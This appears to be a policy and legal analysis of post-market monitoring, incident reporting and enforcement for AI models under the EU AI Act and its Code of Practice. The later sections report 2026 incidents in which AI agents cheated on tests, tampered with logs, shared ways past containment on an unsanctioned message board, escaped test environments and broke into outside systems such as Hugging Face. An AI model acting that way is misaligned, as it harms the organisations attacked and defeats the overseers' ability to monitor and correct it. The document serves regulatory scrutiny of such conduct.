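The overlap between two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose one contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 are in both. If incidents entered the two databases independently, the second would contain about the same share of all incidents as it does of the first one's 200, which is 30%. The true total would then be around 500, of which the databases together list 290. In practice, both draw on much the same English-language press, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

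Reports from people affected would fill some of the gaps. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm, and collecting in one place the AI incident reports that regulators of individual industries already receive. Practitioners also lack agreed methods. The US standards institute NIST held three workshops and reviewed the literature for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). It found repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring and on field studies, in which researchers observe AI in ordinary use.

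### The claim that open weights cannot be monitored

Critics of open release often say that nobody can monitor how an open model is used, and this is true of prompts on private computers. No scan, watermark or report from a cloud company will reveal what a careful person asks a model at home. A government could see those conversations only by searching the computer or requiring surveillance software on it, and either would be a drastic intrusion for the sake of catching a few criminals.

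Many people use open-weight models through companies that can count requests, and often inspect them, just as a closed model's provider can. The largest models need expensive hardware, so much of their use probably goes through these companies, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share.

The claim is also wrong about the model's capabilities. When better agent software appears, anyone can retest the same model file without the publisher's permission and publish the results. The publisher can also retest it, and has less excuse than anyone else for not knowing what its year-old model can do with current tools.

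Critics have a stronger case about what happens after a dangerous capability is discovered. If CAISI finds that a downloaded model can break into hospital computer systems, it can warn the hospitals and help them patch those systems, but neither CAISI nor the publisher can recall the downloaded copies. Monitoring an open-weight model therefore helps mainly when defenders can act on the warning.

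## What the European monitoring duty requires

Providers such as Anthropic developed most of their monitoring voluntarily. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must by law keep assessing that risk after release, but the binding text is short and does not specify methods.

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out four tasks. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It must track, document and report serious incidents, and it must give the model and the hardware it runs on adequate cybersecurity. A provider can't assess the risks of a model's use, or track incidents, without finding out what people do with it. The article doesn't mention post-market monitoring by name, but Recital 114 gives it as one example of how to assess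 risks continuously.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out how companies that have signed it can meet the monitoring duty. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Code's measures therefore don't bind Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which haven't signed, but the Commission will probably judge their alternatives against the Code anyway, since it has no other text as detailed.

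Article 72 requires post-market monitoring by name, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as the recruitment tool from Lyon. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

| | Article 55 | The Code's Safety and Security chapter | Article 72 |
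|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models with systemic risk | The same models, if the provider has signed | High-risk AI systems |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with Article 55 | Binding |
| What the provider looks for | Systemic risks and serious incidents | Signs that a systemic risk has become unacceptable or a report is out of date | Failures to meet the high-risk requirements |
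| Main document | None named | A safety framework, and a report on each model | A monitoring plan |
| How long it lasts | No end stated | Until the model's "retirement" | The system's lifetime |

The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for binding rules with a template for the Article 72 plan. The Omnibus replaced those rules with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

### Light tests at trigger points

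The cycle in the Code begins with tests that need few resources. Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory repeats these tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. It chooses the points and justifies them in its safety framework. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, or an increase in training compute, users, the computing power available for each answer, or the tools the model can use. The Californian company might retest its model every three months, whenever the number of users doubles, and before it connects the model to a web browser.

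These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the chapter's standards for a full evaluation, which normally gives testers at least 20 business days. A company can therefore run them often. However, it can set triggers only for changes it expects or controls. If someone else publishes better agent software for the model, a trigger based on a date or user count won't detect it, so the company also has to monitor developments outside the company.

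### Eleven ways to monitor a model

Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which tools and resources it can use, and what effects it has. The signatory uses this information to judge whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether its report to the AI Office is out of date. If it sells products built on its own model, it must monitor the model in those products as well.

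The chapter lists eleven example methods, which fall into four groups:

- hearing from people, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and regular talks with those affected
- opening the model to study, through community evaluations with public leaderboards and support for independent research
- looking for traces elsewhere, by searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, and by collecting information on breaches of the model's terms of use
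- examining what only the provider can see, through privacy-preserving logs and metadata, and through the hidden reasoning of models whose weights aren't public

Signatories must take this list into account, but no single method is compulsory. A company could run a feedback form and a bug bounty and still miss most misuse. The AI Office would then have to argue that the company's monitoring wasn't "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The company and the AI Office could easily disagree about whether the monitoring met that definition.

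### Access for outside evaluators

The rules on outside evaluators are firmer. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and, if the model has one, to its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers). The evaluators must also get access to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

The company can provide this access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, and it may be stricter about who gets the less protected version. Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management.

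The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on their tests without express permission. It also may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, whether by legal means, such as suing them, or technical ones, such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase systemic risk.

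This promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it seems to protect fewer people, because it is made to independent evaluators who have access under this measure. The researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal training data in 2023 used ordinary accounts, and it is unclear whether people working that way could rely on the promise.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

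Monitoring is useful only if its results can change a decision. For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after the tests, and people who get round the safeguards.

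Under Measure 4.2, the company may keep developing, offering or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't find the risk acceptable, or foresees that it soon won't, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. Two signatories could find the same hacking ability in their models, and one could withdraw its model while the other kept selling. Both would be following the Code if they had justified their risk tiers well. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification but has no fixed standard to judge it against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that companies have been vague about how much risk they would accept, which makes this gap serious.

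Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Trained refusals offer little protection in a downloaded copy, so a developer that plans to publish weights needs other safeguards on the chapter's list, such as filtering the training data.

The list also includes staged access. A company can limit its API to vetted users, widen access gradually based on its monitoring, or hold back the weights at first. Staged access adds little safety if the company moves from one group to the next on a fixed timetable without studying what the last group did.

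### When a company has to update its report

Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the signatory explains why the risk is acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This commits the signatory in advance to some of what its monitoring should look for.

Under Measure 7.6, it has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its explanation. The measure gives these examples:

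- one of the conditions named in the report has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better testing methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

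The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete most updates. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and the full risk assessment the update is based on before releasing the change.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 predates these rules, but it shows how much would depend on the word "materially". OpenAI expected the update to change the model only subtly, so a company in its position would have seen no reason to revise its report. Users' complaints about the model's flattery could then have been grounds for a revision, if flattery on that scale counted as a systemic risk. But OpenAI restored the old version within days, probably before anyone could have finished a revised report.

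Even if none of these events occurs, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

The six-month rule may rarely apply to the companies that release models fastest. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, and a new model needs its own report. Once a company has better models on the market, the six-month rule no longer covers its older ones, even if millions of people still use them. The event-based triggers still apply to those older models, but only if the company notices the event.

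Regular retesting would be especially useful for an old open-weight model, because other people keep improving the software around it. The chapter counts access to tools and computing power among the things that can change a model's risk. If the developer argued that the model needs no six-monthly report because its published file never changes, that would be a poor reading of the chapter.

### The rules for open weights

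According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so publishing weights for research only wouldn't be enough. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

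This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and it doesn't cover the duties in Article 55. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duty to assess and mitigate risks as developers of closed ones.

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on almost 7 trillion. The strongest fine-tuning attack in the "Deep Ignorance" experiments used about 300 million, roughly 22,000 times fewer.

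Under the threshold, a firm that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices avoids duties meant for frontier laboratories. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result also stays far below the threshold, so the original developer has to anticipate such changes. The Code requires the developer's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks to a sufficient degree, and the developer must test the model with at least as much skill as the attackers it has in mind.

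### How one company's release can exempt another

Under Commitment 6, signatories protect a model against theft, leaks and dishonest insiders until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Guarding the weights after publication would serve no purpose.

Another company's actions can also free a signatory from this commitment. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a signatory hosts a closed model that scores 320 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and no earlier open model had scored higher than 320. The signatory would have had to meet the Code's security measures until Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, and could then have dropped them without any change to its own model. The exemption applies even if nobody has assessed the open model's risks, and Moonshot hasn't signed the Code.

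The rule has a sensible basis, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But Commitment 6 doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A closed model could be weaker overall and still be more capable in virology than any open one, and a thief interested in pathogens would want that model. A better rule would require comparing the models separately for each systemic risk.

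The chapter's security measures guard against sabotage as well as theft. They include checks for tampering with training data and limits on who can access the weights. A hospital that relies on the weaker model is just as exposed to sabotage when a stronger one is on Hugging Face. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so a company that used the exemption to drop all protection would be running a legal risk.

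Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so even the world's most capable model at launch could become exempt from the commitment within a year. Read literally, the text would also exempt every model weaker than one whose weights had leaked, as LLaMA's did in 2023.

### One model, first hosted and then published

Suppose the Californian company signs the Code, offers a new model through its API in March 2027 and publishes the weights in September.

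Before March, the provider carries out a full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators. It approves its safety framework at least two weeks before the launch and gives the AI Office its Model Report by launch day. After that, it can study logs, retest the model at its trigger points and admit users in stages.

In September the weights stay the same, but the company gives up its filters, its account bans and its ability to withdraw the model. Measure 7.6 requires a finished report before a "deliberate change to a model", and it is debatable whether this counts as one. The better reading is that the company has to reassess first, because the chapter lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of systemic risk, and Measure 4.2 allows the company to make the model available only if the risk is acceptable. An assessment that assumed working filters can't justify a release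 without them. So the company should attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and send the AI Office a new report before it publishes anything.

The six months in which the model was available only through an API provide evidence for that assessment. If the filters had blocked several competent attempts to get help with a pathogen, the company would know that people capable of such attempts will soon be able to use the model without filters.

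After publication, the methods in Measure 3.5 fare differently:

| Method | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| User feedback, reporting channels, incident forms and talks with affected people | They continue, but many users get the model from a repackager and never see the company's page |
| Bug bounties | They still find faults, but the company can't install fixes on other people's copies |
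| Community evaluations and independent research | They become easier, because anyone can test the same unchanging file |
| Searches of repositories, malware and forums | They continue and become a main source of evidence about misuse |
| Information on breaches of the terms of use | It depends on outsiders noticing, and an open-source licence may contain few terms to breach |
| Logs and metadata | They cover only copies that the company still hosts |
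| Monitoring of hidden reasoning | It ends, because the measure limits it to models without public weights |

The company can still use ten of the eleven methods in some form. But it has no logs for private copies, and logs gave it the best chance of catching a careful attacker who works alone. It can recover some of this information by arranging for cloud hosts to report how customers use the model. The chapter's preamble encourages such agreements with downstream companies, but no measure requires a host to sign one.

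### When does an open model retire?

The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". For a hosted model, this endpoint is clear because the provider switches off access and there is no further use to monitor.

For an open-weight model, the definition could refer only to the developer's own offer or to anyone's. Under the first reading, the Californian company could end its monitoring by deleting the download page, even while thousands of copies and derivatives stayed in use. It would be most tempted to do this just after discovering a serious problem. Under the second, monitoring might never end, because a stranger can keep a copy online for decades.

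The binding law supports a longer duty. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use and sets no end date. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by other people, who can keep using a model after its web page is deleted. Under the chapter's preamble, signatories are also to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

A workable solution would be for developers to keep monitoring a model, less intensively, for as long as it could still add materially to systemic risk. A developer could retest the model once or twice a year with current agent software, follow reports of misuse, and stop when attackers could easily download something better. For most models, this monitoring would last a few years at most. The AI Office could settle the question with short guidance.

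### Models that count as "similarly safe"

A signatory still has to monitor a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it can skip some of the Code's other steps. It doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-month updates.

To qualify for a given risk, the new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. Its scores on suitable quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference, for instance in its safeguards or access to tools, that would foreseeably make it materially more dangerous.

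This works well for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly. Repeating weeks of testing would take up the time of scarce experts who could be examining something new.

The choice of reference model is more questionable. A model qualifies if its provider has put it through the full assessment and sent the report to the AI Office. But it also qualifies if its provider placed it on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, knows enough about it, and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The drafting chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter names OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models of that time. A company can therefore use a model that capable as its reference without having assessed it under the Code. The lack of a known disaster is some evidence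 that these models are safe, but they were hosted with filters around them, so it shows little about an open-weight model with the same scores.

Quick benchmarks can also miss differences that appear only with large token budgets like those AISI used. Two models could both score 5% on a short hacking test but perform very differently when an attacker pays for a long attempt.

The text doesn't clearly stop a company from using each new model as the reference for the next, so small increases in risk could also add up, as they can when several open releases each raise marginal risk. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the signatory has up to six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. Open models can catch up with many closed ones in that time.

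The exemption would be sound if every reference model had passed a full assessment and companies always compared their models with the original reference, using the same tools, the same form of release and a large token budget. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and a review would be a good time to make these changes.

### What the Commission can demand

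A provider's duties would mean little if nobody could check them, so the Act gives the Commission several powers.

The Commission can start by requesting the documents a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55 and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. A signatory's monitoring records would be an obvious thing to request.

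If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives a second ground for evaluation, investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details of that access. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a company that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

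The Commission can then request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

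Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may talk to the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request.

Article 93 doesn't name Article 55 among the duties whose performance the Commission can request. A provider might therefore argue that the Commission can't order it to monitor its model properly, but the Commission could still demand mitigation after an evaluation, restrict the model where "necessary and appropriate", and fine the provider for breaching Article 55. A recital in the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024) also treats mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' obligations.

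According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be three quarters of its turnover, though any fine has to be proportionate. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a requested measure. When setting the amount, it must take into account commitments the provider made under the Code. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

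The AI Office has stronger powers over AI products than over models. If a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, officials can usually inspect the company's premises in the Union, copy records and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. The European Union added these powers in the Omnibus but did not extend them to models themselves.

### Acting before the weights are out

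Withdrawal and recall work only if the provider still controls the model, so for open-weight models the most important power is the power to stop a release in advance.

In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

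The Commission may not get enough information in time to use it. Providers must notify it if a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, so it should know the model exists. But under Measure 7.7 of the Code, a signatory doesn't have to hand over its Model Report until the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

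The AI Office can read the report on a hosted model after launch and still have the company restrict access, but people can make thousands of copies of open weights within three weeks. A developer that wanted its justification checked in time to affect the release would send the full report several weeks before publishing the weights, and the AI Office could make this the normal expectation for open releases.

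## Serious incident reports and the first enforcement cases

Once a model is on the market, the AI Office learns about most of its failures from the provider, which must report the worst ones within days. This duty had its first real test in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

### Which harms count

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures. Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

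- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. For example, if an attack shut down a regional power grid for three days, a company could argue that the disruption, though serious, wasn't irreversible because engineers restarted the grid.

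The AI Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. The difference hardly matters for agents, which run a model inside other software. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that combining a model with other components, such as a user interface, makes it an AI system under the Act.

The list also leaves out breaking into a computer, which is a larger gap. If an agent enters a company's servers and copies some source code, the company is the victim of a crime but may not have suffered any of the four harms. If the agent also takes customers' personal data, the third harm might apply, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't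 binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for the first report and gives cybersecurity breaches a category of their own.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
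| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the signatory can't wait for proof. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

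In the first report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence linking the model to the incident. It also describes its own response and any action it recommends to the authorities, and notes anything it doesn't yet know. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it sends a final report that also analyses the cause, including what the model produced, what inputs it received and which safeguards failed.

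If a company learned on 1 March that its model had taken part in a serious break-in, its first report would be due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that expects lawsuits may need that assurance before it reports on mere suspicion.

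The deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors poorly gets more time. To limit this, the Code directs signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report one. A developer of an open-weight model may depend on these sources almost entirely, and its deadline doesn't start if nobody identifies the model used in a break-in.

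### How near misses reach the AI Office

Signatories don't have to file a separate report on a near miss, but the AI Office can still learn about one in two ways. If the near miss is part of a pattern that the company can reasonably connect to a serious incident, the company includes it in its report on that incident. The company may also have to update its Model Report if the near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

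If an agent tries to break into a hospital and fails because the hospital has just changed its passwords, the AI Office might therefore hear of it only after a later attempt succeeds. The company might not tell the Office sooner unless it concluded that the failed attempt had undermined its earlier assessment. That judgement is difficult to leave to the company, because it would have to admit that its assessment was wrong. Requiring companies to report every near miss would also cause problems, because agents try forbidden actions fairly often in tests and most attempts are trivial.

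### DSEwiki and RubyGems, May 2026

DSEwiki is a small German-language wiki for programmers, based in Graz, that anyone can edit. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents went against their instructions and used it as a message board, leaving about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report. They exchanged answers to test questions and advice on getting past the restrictions meant to contain them. Outside research made the episode public on 4 September. OpenAI's leaders had already known about it for weeks, according to the press report that Cornelißen cites.

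It is unclear which incident report the AI Office had received. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said, "We have indeed received an incident report." But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach in July.

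The second incident in May involved RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed it on 11 September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and, among other things, looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

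OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right. If the researchers are right and the attempt failed, the incident was at most a near miss, which also doesn't need a separate report. Either way, the AI Office would have wanted to see the evidence, and outsiders revealed the incident about four months after it happened.

### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

The third incident did much more damage. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the download site for models. OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and reported it to the AI Office. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

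OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills and to tamper with logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved.

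The difference between two agents and 700 shows why the Code requires later reports as well as a quick first one. It also shows the value of outside investigators. However, OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the two incidents in May fell outside it.

OpenAI states in its technical report that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company could already detect this behaviour in a model it sold, but its research agents could run for days without setting off an effective alarm. It now plans to restrict its research systems' network access, improve their monitoring and alerts, check agents' written reasoning and centralise its incident response.

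### The incidents at Anthropic

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by pursuing their tasks and discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic, rather than the models, was responsible for the configuration error. A model that believes it is attacking a practice target is less worrying than one that knows it is attacking a company, but the organisation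 it attacks suffers a break-in either way.

| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned of it | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | May 2026 | From outside research on 4 September | No report according to Euractiv, though Regnier's remark suggests otherwise |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 2026 | From independent researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
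| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 7–13 July 2026, the period OpenAI defined | From OpenAI in July | An incident report, and further documents |
| Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | During cybersecurity tests | From Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September | Documents that Anthropic provided voluntarily |

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the attack arguably caused neither serious harm to property nor a breach of fundamental-rights duties. On this reading of Article 3(49), OpenAI did more than the Act required.

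*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The strongest support for a duty to report comes from the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which both cover serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code, so it could hardly argue that an attack by hundreds of its agents on another company was outside the five-day category. The case for a duty to report is weaker against a company that hasn't signed. A court would have to interpret Article 3(49) itself, and neither the guidelines nor the Code can add to the four harms it lists.

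The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the incidents in May and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could object to a fine for not sending a report due before that date, but it would have more trouble defending a failure to report that continued into September.

### The research exemption

Even if the harm is serious enough, the Act may not apply to the activity that caused it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider testing out of the AI Office's reach because of the Act's exemption for research. Three provisions support them:

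- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

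Article 2(6) is the weakest of the three for a company like OpenAI, which develops its models to sell them. Article 2(8) is the strongest because it explicitly covers testing. A company could argue that an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is testing, and remains so even if the model escapes.

However, Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model is placed on the market, so it would be hard to apply to a test of a model that customers in the EU can already use. It also doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside one, so the accident doesn't fit the definition well.

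Article 55 itself is a stronger basis for applying the Act, because it also requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's *development*. Under Recital 115, providers should likewise file a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". These words would mean very little if everything a company did during development were exempt. However, a recital can't override an article, and the companies' lawyers could answer that the words refer to the development of models already on the market, such as further training of a model that customers are using.

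In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. This argument could matter if the company uses an internal model for a process essential to a service it sells. It would be harder to make for a model that has only been used in tests.

Two invented cases show how much could depend on a model's release date. A laboratory tests a model that it already sells in the EU, and the model escapes and breaks into a cloud company. A second laboratory has the same accident with a stronger model that it hasn't released. The first laboratory would have difficulty invoking Article 2(8), while the second would have a fairly good case. The cloud company suffers the same damage in both cases, and the AI Office probably has more reason to worry about the second model.

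The exemption makes sense because researchers need to build and test models without treating each experiment as a product. A laboratory that expected a fine whenever a test went badly might also run fewer dangerous tests or record less about them. But this reasoning applies to what happens inside the laboratory, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's research.

The Commission can avoid part of this dispute. Under the Code, a near miss or serious incident involving a *similar* model can require a company to update its report on a model already on the market. If OpenAI's research agents broke out of their test environment, the AI Office can ask whether the models OpenAI sells might do the same, and whether its risk assessment for those models took the escape into account. The exemption wouldn't prevent these questions, because they concern released models.

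### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office began to use its powers before the argument about the exemption became public. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it could start enforcing the rules, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

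Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The same day, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's panel of scientific experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". According to Constantin, the security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

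OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the cases an EU investigation and notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

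In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions as reported by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

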